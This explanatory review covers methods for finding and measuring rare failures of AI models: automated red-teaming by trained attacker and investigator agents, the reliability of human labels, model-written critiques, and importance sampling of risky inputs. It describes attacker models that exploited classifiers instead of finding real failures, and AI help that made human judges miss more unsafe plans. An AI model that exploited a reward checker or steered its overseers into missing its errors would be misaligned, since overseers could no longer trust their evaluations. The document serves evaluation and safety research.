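Automated search can sometimes find failures faster. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes models trained to make another model produce a given behaviour, with success rates above 80%. Some of the targets were exact strings of text, which a program can check. Others were behaviours described in a rubric, which a person or a model has to interpret. *ProbeLLM* (2026), another automated search, requires a verified correct answer to every test question, so a language model only has to compare the tested model's answer with the verified one.

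Redwood had neither kind of check for its stories. It trained two filters on somewhat different data and rewarded an attacking model for text on which they disagreed. If one filter classifies a sentence as harmless and the other classifies it as describing an injury, one of them must be wrong, and nobody has to read the sentence to know that. But the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. The team wanted injuries that a filter had missed, but the attacker often produced harmless sentences that one filter had flagged by mistake. It also kept writing much the same thing, a common fault called mode collapse. The team didn't pursue the idea far enough to collect proper data on it.

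Rare failures are hard to learn from, even with a reliable verdict. An attacker that succeeds once in a million attempts almost never receives a reward, so its rewards rarely show which changes are improvements. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes a remedy that draws samples from a second model and uses them to calculate a lower bound on how likely the behaviour is. Rewarding the attacker for raising this bound gives it a smoother signal than rewarding only successes.

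### Explore, establish, exploit

Most automated searches for failures rely on an existing classifier that recognises them. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) pointed out, as Ziegler had, that anyone who already has such a classifier could use it to filter out failures. Their method, in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, starts without a classifier and uses human labels to build one.

1. Explore: collect many outputs from the model, group similar ones by their internal representations, and sample evenly from the groups, so that people don't label the same kind of output over and over.
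2. Establish: have people read the sample, settle what counts as a failure and label it. Train a failure classifier on the labels.
3. Exploit: train an attacking model to write prompts. Its reward is the classifier's confidence that the answer is a failure, plus a bonus for prompts that differ from one another.

In the main experiment, the researchers looked for obviously false statements from a version of GPT-3. Contractors gave two labels to each of 20,000 statements. When the researchers read the sample, they found that many statements were vague, obscure or matters of opinion, so they added "neither" to "true" and "false". Of the statements, 60% counted as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither. The two contractors gave the same answer for 60.5% of the statements, and for 11.7% one said true and the other false.

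The classifier classified 30% of the original statements as false, compared with 74% of the statements that the attacker's prompts produced. Nobody labelled the second group, so the 74% figure depends entirely on the classifier, which was not very accurate. On validation data, it identified only 44% of the statements that people had labelled false. Casper and colleagues argue that accuracy matters less here than whether the classifier gives the attacker a useful reward.

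Most of the attacker's prompts were about Republicans, Democrats, Obama and Russia, although the training data contained hardly any false statements about politics. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier had learned something general about falsehood. It could equally mean that the attacker had moved to a subject where the classifier had little training and was easy to fool. Many of the sample outputs they print are too garbled to be true or false. A few hundred more human labels would have shown which explanation was right.

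They did show that the human labels mattered, by training the same attacker against two classifiers that had learned from other sources.

| Source of the classifier's labels | Judged false before the attack | Judged false after it | What the attack produced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, on GPT-3's statements | 30% | 74% | Political text, some of it like misinformation |
| CREAK, an existing collection of true and false claims | 61% | 95% | Toxic and violent text that made no real claims |
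| ChatGPT, on the same GPT-3 statements | 17% | 76% | Toxic text and code-like nonsense |

All three attacks looked successful from the percentages. The researchers had to read the outputs to discover that two of the attacks had exploited the classifier without finding any falsehoods. ChatGPT's labels matched the contractors' on only 54% of the statements, though the 2023 version was much worse at interpreting text than current models are.

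A smaller experiment tried to elicit toxic text from GPT-2, an older model, with an existing toxicity classifier standing in for human labellers. This classifier labelled the first sample and later judged the attack's results, a check the main experiment lacked, while the attacker trained against a separate classifier. The share of text judged toxic rose from under 1% to 31%. When the researchers removed the bonus for variety, the attacker's prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them elicited toxic text.

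The method is attractive because people label only once, and developers can then run the attacker as often as they like. But the first sample has to contain failures. Of the 20,000 statements labeled, 22% were false, which supplied about 4,400 examples. If failures were as rare as in Redwood's baseline system, which failed 0.003% of the time, 20,000 outputs would contain fewer than one on average. Sampling for variety might find more, but a developer with a very rare failure would probably still need people to write the first examples.

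### Searches since 2025, and who checked the hits

Newer searches learn where to look as they go. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, looked for questions that make an AI meeting assistant misreport a meeting. One language model, the planner, picks types of question to try, such as who said what or in which order things happened. Another writes the questions, and an LLM judge scores the assistant's answers. The planner uses the scores to choose the next batch, with the help of a formula that ranks each type of question:

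priority = failure rate so far + √(ln N / k)

N is the total number of questions asked, and k is the number of this type. After 100 questions, a type tried four times gets a bonus of 1.07, and one tried 50 times gets 0.30. The search therefore returns to types that have produced failures while still testing types it has rarely tried.

The full system found a failure in 7.1% of its questions, compared with 2.9% when it chose question types at random. The two versions did equally well at the start, and the gap grew as the planner received more scores. Without the formula, the rate was 6.2%, a difference from the full system that could be chance, so most of the gain came from how the planner used past results.

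But an LLM judge decided what counted as a failure. Khairy and colleagues tested the judge mainly against ratings from another company's language model, and audited those ratings themselves. Nobody reviewed all the failures that the search found. Because the planner directs the search to where the judge reports failures, some of the gain may come from questions on which the judge is wrong.

*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) used a language model to play a patient talking to a mental health chatbot. At each turn, the model chose one of six strategies, such as seeking reassurance or revealing a crisis. The search treated these choices as a tree and spent more attempts on branches that had already led to failures. It found 67 distinct failures, while random choices found 29 with the same amount of computing. Mental health practitioners reviewed some of the results. In the most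 common kind of failure, the chatbot answered each hopeless remark only with sympathy, until the simulated patient felt worse than at the start. Each reply looks acceptable on its own, so a reviewer has to read the whole conversation to see the problem.

Of these searches, the one by Chandra and colleagues has the best human check, though it is a small one. Three practitioners read 12 of the transcripts and agreed in 10 cases on whether there was a concern. They all recognised the sympathetic spiral as a problem. Chandra and colleagues had picked two transcripts from each category, including borderline ones, so the review doesn't show how many of the 67 failures were real. The model that detected the failures had a precision of 0.73 on segments labelled by people, so roughly one in four of its alarms there was false.

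Audits, which examine a fixed set of cases rather than search for new ones, have been checked more thoroughly. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), three medical experts judged each of 400 cases from teams of AI agents, half of which an automated auditor had flagged. The reported agreement scores imply that the experts confirmed about three quarters of the flagged cases and found almost no failures among the others. If a developer had people read only the cases that such an auditor flagged, about one reading in four would be wasted.

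*One note in three* (2026) examined the notes that AI scribes write for doctors. A physician co-author reviewed 30 possible errors without knowing which ones the study's review panel had accepted. The physician upheld 20 of the 21 errors the panel had accepted and all nine it had rejected, so the panel had evidently thrown out real failures. But because the physician upheld 29 of the 30, it's hard to know how readily they would have dismissed a false one.

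Expert time also limits *MLIP Detective* (2026), in which AI agents search for failures in models that predict the forces between atoms. An expert has to examine every serious candidate and may need to run new reference calculations, so the number of confirmed failures depends on how many hours the experts can give. The agents also rarely proposed a kind of failure that the human-written specification didn't already cover. A person has to revise the specification before the agents can search for a new kind.

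## How far can the human labels be trusted?

When failures are rare, even a small rate of human error can make most of the flags wrong. Suppose people label 100,000 cases, and one in 1,000 is a failure. The labellers miss 10% of the failures and wrongly flag 0.5% of the acceptable cases. They flag 90 real failures along with about 500 acceptable cases, so only about 15% of the flagged cases are real failures. A developer who trained a filter on these flags would mostly teach it to block acceptable outputs. The failure rate would also appear to be 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate of 0.1%.

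One remedy is to have a second person label the 590 flagged cases and keep only those that both people flag. This adds about 0.6% to the work. If the two people make mistakes independently, the second person confirms 81 of the real failures and two or three of the false flags, so about 97% of the remaining flags are real. But the process now misses 19 of the 100 failures, because a failure drops out if either person misses it.

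A third label on the cases where the first two people disagree recovers most of that loss.

| Procedure | Labels | Failures found, of 100 | Acceptable cases flagged | Share of flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One label per case | 100,000 | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Second label on flagged cases, and both must agree | 100,590 | 81 | 2.5 | 97% |
| Second label on flagged cases, and a third person settles disagreements | 101,100 | 89 | 5 | 95% |
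| Two labels on every case, and a third person settles disagreements | 201,000 | 97 | 7.5 | 93% |

The ten failures that the first reader missed are much harder to recover, because they are scattered among more than 99,000 unflagged cases. A second reading of all those cases would find nine of the ten, or one for every 11,000 labels.

### When labellers share a mistake

All of this assumes that the two people make errors independently. Suppose half of the 500 false flags come from a misreading they share, such as flagging any story in which a character quotes a threat, although the definition allows such stories. The second person then confirms those 250 false flags, and only about 24% of the flags left after the second check are real. If the two people share all their errors, the second label corrects none of them.

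Their agreement wouldn't reveal the problem. Even in the original example, two people who each labelled every case would agree on 99% of them, because nearly all the cases are acceptable and both people would pass them. If they also made the same mistakes, they would agree even more often.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a shared mistake of this kind. Labellers judged conversations against detailed written definitions of categories such as non-violent crime. A conversation could belong to several categories, but the labellers tended to pick only one. For example, if they had marked a conversation as financial harm, they didn't also mark it as non-violent crime. A second labeller who understood the task the same way would have made the same mistake.

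Shared mistakes also limit how much a vote can help. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the formula for independent labellers who are each right with probability p. A majority of three is right with probability

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which turns 70% accuracy into 78%, and 90% into 97%. When p is below one half, voting makes things worse. If 60% of people misjudge a certain type of case, a majority of three misjudges it 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven 75% of the time.

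Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual labels were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote over an average of 5.5 labels per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If labellers made their mistakes independently, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so some sentences evidently misled most of the people who checked them.

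### Slips, unclear definitions and failures nobody recognises

A labeller may make a careless mistake, such as skipping a line or clicking the wrong button. Different people make these mistakes on different cases, so a second label catches most of them. Audits also help, and in Road Runner, 20 minutes spent correcting labels made a large difference.

Careful people can also disagree because the definition is unclear. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't specify whether quoting such language in a lesson breaks it. A vote on such a case only shows which reading is more popular. The solution is to collect the cases on which people disagree, decide them, and write the decisions into the definition. Sometimes the wording is clear but people differ about what is harmful.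 The people responsible for the model then have to choose whose view counts. If they use a majority vote, they choose the majority's view without discussing whether it should be the one that counts.

Developers could find out which problem they have by asking labellers for their reasons, but this takes time, and people often can't report accurately how they decided. Oesterling and colleagues infer each labeller's rules from the labels. Their software marks which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, then fits a simple model for each labeller. The model classes a text as safe unless certain concepts count against it. Comparing these models shows, for example, that one person flags every mention of a weapon and another doesn't. The models predicted AI annotators' labels with over 80% accuracy, which is good enough to suggest where a definition needs work but hardly good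 enough to correct individual labels.

Raters often disagree widely about safety. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters from 30 demographic groups judged 1,000 pairs of a prompt and an AI-made image, with about 32 responses per pair. Their reliability score was 0.24, on a scale where 1 normally means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The project deliberately recruited people with different backgrounds and asked how harmful each image was, so much of this disagreement probably reflects real differences of opinion.

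Fixed safety categories and a small trained team reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it. The 12 annotators of *Aegis2.0* (2025), a collection of labelled conversations, agreed about 74% of the time. In *Improving Labeling Consistency*, three people given a detailed definition were not unanimous on 23 of every 1,000 conversations when labelling hate speech, and on 301 when labelling non-violent crime. Redwood's labellers disagreed far more often on snippets written to fool the filter than on ordinary ones, so adversarial training needs labels for the cases on which labellers agree least.

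The third source of error is a failure that the labeller can't recognise. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors at OpenAI reviewed AI-written code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but they still missed bugs, sometimes because they didn't know the software library involved. Labellers who share a gap in their knowledge will all pass the same bug, so comparing their labels doesn't reveal it. Developers need labellers who know more, or tools that let ordinary labellers see what an expert would see.

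### More labels per case, or more cases?

Labelling a case a second time uses money that could have paid to label a new one. Sheng and colleagues asked which helps more when training a classifier. They took 12 datasets with known answers and simulated labellers by reversing some of the answers at random.

In one dataset of mushrooms, when labels were right only 60% of the time, relabelling the same 100 mushrooms improved the classifier more than labelling new ones. When labels were right 80% of the time and the classifier started with 50 mushrooms, labelling new ones was better. New cases are most useful while the classifier still improves quickly with each one, and cleaner labels help more once it has levelled off.

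Whether to collect several labels per case also depends on how much a new case costs. Sheng and colleagues tested a setting in which obtaining a case cost three times as much as labelling it. With labels that were right 60% of the time, taking a majority vote of five labels per case beat using single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Failures that people write on purpose, as Redwood's contractors did, are also expensive to obtain.

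Later experiments support the point about noise. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added wrong labels to a dataset of handwritten digits and found that relabelling helped more when more of the labels were wrong. But labels that are wrong 40% of the time are unusually bad.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, cite work by Chen and colleagues in which language models trained on realistically noisy labels did better with single labels on more cases than with several labels on fewer cases. Dorner and Hardt themselves prove that one label per case is best for a different task, finding out which of two finished classifiers is more accurate.

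Suppose each label is right with probability q, and one classifier is more accurate than the other by ε. The better classifier's measured lead is then (2q − 1)ε on average, because wrong labels hide part of it. Three labels per case raise q but leave only a third as many cases. The reliability of the comparison depends roughly on the measured lead times the square root of the number of cases, so three labels pay off only if they multiply 2q − 1 by more than √3, or about 1.73. By the majority formula, they multiply it by

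1 + 2q(1 − q)

which is never more than 1.5. For labels that are right 80% of the time, it is 1.32. This calculation is only approximate, but Dorner and Hardt also give a full proof for large budgets, and they found no exception when they checked nearly five billion smaller settings by computer.

They name three situations in which the advice may fail:

- Developers need a precise error rate, and a ranking isn't enough.
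- New cases are expensive to obtain.
- Label errors favour the worse classifier.

Label errors can easily favour the worse classifier when failures are rare. Suppose filter A blocks ten failures that filter B passes, and B passes nine acceptable cases that A blocks. A is then right on one more case than B. The labellers in the opening example are right on 90% of failures and 99.5% of acceptable cases. On average, their labels give A a lead of 8 on the ten failures and B a lead of 8.9 on the nine acceptable cases, so B appears better. More cases of the same kind only strengthen this wrong conclusion. With a majority of three independent labels, A's lead rises to 9.4 and B's to 9.0, so A appears better.

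So the two results are compatible. A developer who wants to rank filters on a balanced set of cases should label each case once. A developer who wants to measure the failure rate itself, or whose labellers miss failures much more often than they flag acceptable cases, has good reason to pay for repeated labels.

People can relabel some cases more often than others. Sheng and colleagues gave each case three noisy labels, then compared ways of choosing which cases to label again. Choosing cases on which both the labels and the trained model were uncertain gave an average accuracy of 79.5%, against 73.7% when they spread the labels evenly. Choosing the cases with the most evenly split labels worked badly in the long run, because most of the new labels went to the same few cases. That method also never went back to cases on which all three labels agreed, although 23% of such unanimous labels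 are wrong when each label has a 60% chance of being right.

The individual labels are also worth keeping after a vote. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2025) discusses evidence that a model learns more efficiently from all the raw labels if it can represent the uncertainty in them. If it can't, majority labels are safer. On one dataset with 40% of the labels wrong, *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) found that keeping the labels separate worked better only when each case had fewer than 15 labels. Few developers buy that many, but those who store only the majority verdict can't try both methods.

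### Critiques written by a model

An AI can help people notice failures they would otherwise overlook. It writes a critique that quotes a passage and explains what may be wrong with it. The hope is that checking a claimed error is easier than finding it unaided. In an early test, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people who saw a model's critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The gain was the same for flaws that people had planted to mislead readers.

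McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of code. In one test, contractors hid bugs in ChatGPT's answers and described each one, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did.

Another test used answers in which an earlier rater had found a bug. Some reviewers wrote their reviews from scratch, and others started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. The reviewers with help covered the serious problems more completely, and judges who didn't know who had written each review preferred theirs 60% of the time. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Reviewers with help deleted some of these, and their rate of false and trivial complaints fell between the rates for people alone and the model alone.

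Developers can adjust this trade-off. McAleese and colleagues generated many critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest score:

score = predicted human rating + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. The researchers didn't know which value of λ would give the best training data.

Researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they rated only 6% similarly poorly. The comparison overstates how much critiques help a reader, because the 24% comes only from answers the model had flagged. It does show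 that a model can pick out answers whose ratings are more likely to change on a second review.

Critiques had no significant effect on a harder task. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. The critic mostly couldn't find the bugs either.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

The newest large study of people and AI judging together suggests that an AI's help can make people worse at catching its errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The most common verdict among three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The people and Sonnet made different mistakes, so someone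 who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those for which its confidence was high, and left the rest to the person.

| | No help | Sonnet's possible answers | No help | Gemini's partial answers |
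| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where that model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because people did better where the model was right and much worse where it was wrong. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was correct, people rarely chose the correct one. Gemini usually filled in most of the parts itself, including 96% of them on one set of questions.

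For rare failures, the results on agents' plans are the most worrying. People without help missed 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans. Those shown Sonnet's answers missed 18.8% and those shown Gemini's missed 15.1%, though both groups were more accurate on safe plans. At the Sonnet rate, nearly twice as many failures in the opening example would get past the first reader, and a second label on the flagged cases wouldn't catch them. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared groups and did not establish that the help caused the difference. Their raters were also online workers paid $15 for about an hour, and experts might defer less to a model's answers.

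How accurately people judge seems to depend heavily on what the AI shows them. Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of help with fact-checking and looked at the 280 sentences where their AI was least confident. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right and significantly worse where it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and quotations from web pages, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged incorrectly, their accuracy went from 61.5% to 64.0%, a difference that could be chance, so the evidence did no measurable harm.

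Even the evidence stopped improving labels once the same pool of raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Help that included the AI's verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than working alone. A developer who gives labellers an AI assistant therefore has to keep testing it against unaided labels. Shi and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet tested, asking people for their own verdict before showing them any advice, which would also supply those unaided labels.

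## How can a learned estimator choose which cases people check?

A learned estimator can reduce the number of acceptable cases that people read by choosing which cases they see. This can work even if the estimator's predictions are unreliable, because people still supply every label. The best way to choose cases depends on what the labels are for.

Suppose an estimator scores 100,000 outputs, and people read the 100 with the highest scores and find 40 failures. This works well for a developer who wants failure examples, but it leaves the failure rate unknown because nobody read the other 99,900 outputs. To measure the rate, people have to read some low-scoring outputs too, and the developer has to know how likely each output was to be picked. The 40 failures may also be of little use for training a failure classifier that already gives them high scores. It would learn more from outputs that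 it scores wrongly or with low confidence.

A method designed for one of these aims can do badly at another. *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2023) looks for failure patterns, which are groups of similar cases that a fixed classifier gets wrong. After people label each batch of cases, the method re-estimates how likely the classifier is to be wrong on each unlabelled case. It then picks a batch that mixes likely errors with variety, so that people can confirm suspected patterns and discover new ones. In the paper's experiments, active learning methods, which choose cases to label so that retraining improves a classifier, did poorly at finding these patterns.

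### Predicting failure before the agent runs

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at the AI company DeepMind built failure predictors for two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around racetracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if the body fell.

Each episode starts from an input x, which is the shape of the track or the body's starting pose. The failure predictor f(x) estimates the probability that the episode will end in failure. (The same start can turn out differently each time, so even a perfect predictor could only give a probability.) Computing f(x) costs next to nothing compared with running the agent, which makes the following search possible:

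1. Draw n inputs at random, as they occur in use.
2. Compute f(x) for each of them.
3. Run the agent on the input with the highest score.
4. If it doesn't fail, draw n new inputs and repeat.

Uesato and colleagues drew a fresh set of inputs each time because a predictor may be wrong about which input is most dangerous. If the predictor were perfect, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly on that one input.

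| | Driving | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs scored for each episode run (n) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, random inputs | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |

The episode counts and reductions are medians over five agents in each task, so the ratios of the counts don't exactly match the reductions. Scoring more inputs per episode shortened the search further. It took 3 episodes in driving and 11 for the humanoid with ten times as many inputs, and 23 and 173 with a tenth as many.

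In the humanoid task, the search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the whole process was about 61 times faster.

Uesato and colleagues also tried the simpler method of rerunning the agent on inputs that had made it fail during training. For the humanoid, this usually beat random testing, taking a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all its old failures and still failed on other inputs, so rerunning the old ones revealed nothing. A developer who tests a retrained model only on past failures could miss its remaining failures in the same way.

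A simulator judged every episode in these experiments, so the reduction in human labels is inferred. If a person judged the episodes instead, as accurately as the simulator, they would watch 198 or 3,100 times fewer before finding a failure.

### Learning from weaker agents

A failure predictor needs examples of failures, but a safe agent produces very few. After about 300,000 episodes of training, the humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Running it for another 300,000 episodes would have produced only about three failures.

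Uesato and colleagues instead used episodes from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often, but left out the very beginning, when it failed all the time. The predictor received the input, a number for how far training had progressed and, for agents trained with random noise added to their actions, the amount of noise. It could then learn which inputs were difficult and how the risk of failure changed as the agent improved. The developers had already run these episodes to train the agent, so collecting the data required no extra episodes.

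A simplified model explains why this can work. Suppose the probability of failure is the product of two parts:

f(x, agent) = g(x) × h(agent)

Here g(x) is the difficulty of the input, and h is how prone the agent is to fail. If an earlier agent fails 100 times as often as the final one, the same number of episodes contains 100 times as many failures to learn g from. The final agent's h is still hard to learn, but an error in h multiplies every score by the same factor, so the most dangerous inputs still rank highest.

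When people label the failures, a learned estimator could avoid much of the increase in labeling cost as the model gets safer. In Pong, for example, a predictor that learned from the untrained agent's failures could choose which of the trained agent's episodes a person watches.

Real agents don't divide so neatly into g and h, and the method depends on later agents' failures resembling earlier ones. Uesato and colleagues say it is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those before. In Redwood's injury project, the resemblance was strong, since snippets that fooled the last filter worked nearly as well on earlier filters. But adversarial training removes the failures that developers know about, so those that remain may be the ones least like the failures people labeled earlier.

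### Sampling suspicious inputs and correcting for it

Importance sampling uses the same predictor to measure the failure rate. Let p(x) be the probability that input x occurs in use. The developer instead draws x with probability q(x), which is higher than p(x) for inputs the predictor rates as likely to fail. To correct for this, the developer counts each failure as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. If an input is drawn 50 times as often as it occurs in use, a failure on it counts as 1/50. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these counts divided by the number of cases labelled.

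On average, each input contributes

q(x) × (true probability of failure) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x) × (true probability of failure)

to the estimate. The q(x) cancels, and adding up the right-hand side over all inputs gives the failure rate. The estimate is therefore correct on average, however bad the predictor is, as long as every input that can fail has some chance of being drawn. A bad predictor makes the estimate vary more from one sample to the next.

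The size of that variation depends on the average squared count, which is the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all inputs. Uesato and colleagues prove that it is smallest when q(x) is proportional to

p(x) × √f(x)

If two inputs are equally common and one is 100 times as likely to fail, the developer should draw it only ten times as often. In practice, the procedure is:

1. Draw an input as it occurs in use.
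2. Keep it with probability √f(x) and otherwise discard it.
3. Run the agent on the inputs kept, and label the results.
4. Add up 1/√f(x) over the failures, and divide by the number of labels.
5. Multiply by the average of √f(x) over a very large set of inputs, which needs no labels.

An error that multiplies every score by the same factor cancels out in step 5, so this method also depends on relative scores. Uesato and colleagues also let developers replace the square root with another power. A smaller power makes the method rely less on the predictor, which may work better if the predictor underestimates some risks.

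In driving, importance sampling needed 750 episodes for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true failure rate in 95% of runs. Random sampling needed 11,000, which is 14 times as many. For the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes and random sampling needed 510,000, which is 34 times as many. These savings are smaller than in the search because a search can stop at one failure, whereas an estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

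The estimates also helped choose which version of an agent to use. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Under random testing, 36 never failed, so it couldn't rank those 36. With importance sampling, the researchers could pick a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The agent's failure rate went up and down during training, so taking the latest version would have been a poor choice.

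### A worked example

Suppose 99.9% of inputs are safe and fail with probability 0.000001, while the other 0.1% are risky and fail with probability 0.1. The overall failure rate is then about 0.0101%, or one in 9,900, and risky inputs cause about 99% of the failures.

A developer wants the standard error (the typical size of the random error) to be 10% of the failure rate. If people read cases chosen at random, they need to see about 100 failures, which takes about 990,000 labels. With a perfect failure predictor and the square-root rule, they need about 17,000 labels.

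| | Safe inputs | Risky inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of inputs in use | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Probability of failure | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| Share of the cases people read | 76% | 24% |
| What one failure counts | 1.3 | 0.0042 |

The 17,000 labels would include about 400 failures. At the $12.66 per transcript that *TRAIL*'s annotators earned, labeling would cost about $215,000 instead of $12.5 million. Picking the 17,000 takes more computation, because the failure predictor must score about 13 million inputs. But the predictor needs only the input, so the agent has to run only on the 17,000 selected.

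Drawing inputs in direct proportion to p(x)f(x), without the square root, would again take 990,000 labels to reach the standard error the developer wants, because a few estimates would be wildly wrong. Risky inputs would get 99% of the labels, and a failure on a safe input would get a weight of 101. Most samples of 17,000 would give a good estimate, but about one in 6,000 would contain a failure on a safe input, and that single failure would raise the estimate to about 60 times the true rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a paper on measuring very low error rates in language models, gives the rule without the square root as the best one, which is right if each input either always causes a failure or never does.

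A developer who knew that a predictor was perfect wouldn't need labels, because the average of f(x) over many inputs would be the failure rate. If the developer trusted only its division of inputs into safe and risky, people could label 900 risky inputs and ignore the rest, and the estimate would be 1% too low. So most of the 17,000 labels guard against the predictor being wrong. About 12,900 of them go to safe inputs, where people would almost certainly find no failures.

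### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

Suppose the predictor can't recognise half of the risky inputs and gives them the same score as the safe inputs, although they still fail one time in ten. Among 17,000 cases chosen with this predictor, people would read only about seven of these unrecognised inputs, and 48% of the time none of the seven would fail. In that case, the estimated failure rate would be about 0.005%, half the true rate, which hasn't changed. The estimate would also look precise, because the 230 or so failures that people did find would imply a standard error of only about 7%.

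The rest of the time, people would find at least one hidden failure, which counts 316 times as much as a familiar one. A single hidden failure raises the estimate to about 0.012%, and two raise it to about 0.019%. The estimate is still right on average over many samples, but a developer normally has only one sample. If the predictor gave hidden failures a score of zero, people would never read those inputs, and every estimate would be about half the true rate.

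Labelling more low-scoring inputs lowers the upper limit on their failure rate only slowly. If people label 12,900 of them and find no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.023% for low-scoring inputs. That is more than twice the overall failure rate that the developer is trying to measure. In this example, 17,000 labels on chosen inputs give slightly less protection than 17,000 on random inputs against failures that the predictor doesn't recognise.

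*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses a safeguard called defensive sampling, which draws a fixed share of the cases at the rates they occur in use. If that share is one half, no failure can have a weight above 2. This would change little in the example, because the square-root rule already draws safe inputs about as often as they occur. Without the square root, fewer than 2% of samples would contain a hidden failure, so defensive sampling would help much more.

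Uesato and colleagues propose running random sampling and importance sampling side by side. If random sampling finds several failures, the developer uses its estimate. Otherwise, the developer uses the estimate from importance sampling. This takes at most twice as many labels as random sampling alone. It wouldn't solve the problem in the example, because 17,000 randomly chosen cases would include only one or two failures on average. The developer would usually have to use the importance sampling estimate, which may be half the true rate.

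A predictor can also give unfamiliar inputs higher scores. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues used a predictor that compares each input with the 32 most similar ones in its training data and raises the estimated risk if even those are far away. People then check more of the unfamiliar inputs. This helps find a new kind of failure only if it comes from inputs that are far from the training data by the predictor's measure of similarity.

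Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictors covered the different kinds of failure well, because their estimates would have varied wildly if the predictors had neglected an important kind. They could compare these estimates with the true failure rates because they had simulated 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. No developer could afford to check a predictor with that many human labels.

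False flags by labellers inflate the estimate with importance sampling, as they do with random reading, but correcting them requires rechecking fewer cases. If people wrongly flag 0.5% of acceptable cases, a second person would have about 500 flagged cases to recheck, compared with about 5,000 if people had read at random.

### Later methods for language models

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to measure how well language models classify text, for example as hate speech. A second model, with a few labelled examples in its prompt, chose which cases to label. It favoured cases where its predictions differed most from those of the model under test, and weights in the estimate corrected for this uneven selection.

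The error of the estimates was typically 25% to 50% lower than when cases were chosen at random, with a median reduction of 32%. Berrada and colleagues measured squared error, which halves when the number of labels doubles, so the median reduction means that about a third fewer labels would give the same error. This saving is useful but far smaller than the savings Uesato and colleagues found, probably because mistakes on these tasks are too common and too evenly spread for selection to help as much.

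The model that chooses the cases can be smaller than the one under test. A model with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing one ten times its size, and Berrada and colleagues could choose cases without first running the larger model on them. But their method did badly on one dataset, which they traced to many wrong labels.

A developer with a single sample can't see how much the estimate would vary between samples, so Berrada and colleagues also devised a way to estimate this from one sample. Their approximate 95% intervals for the error contained the true value 88% of the time. This is fairly good for ordinary mistakes, but in the example with the hidden failures, a developer whose sample contained none of them would have no sign that they exist.

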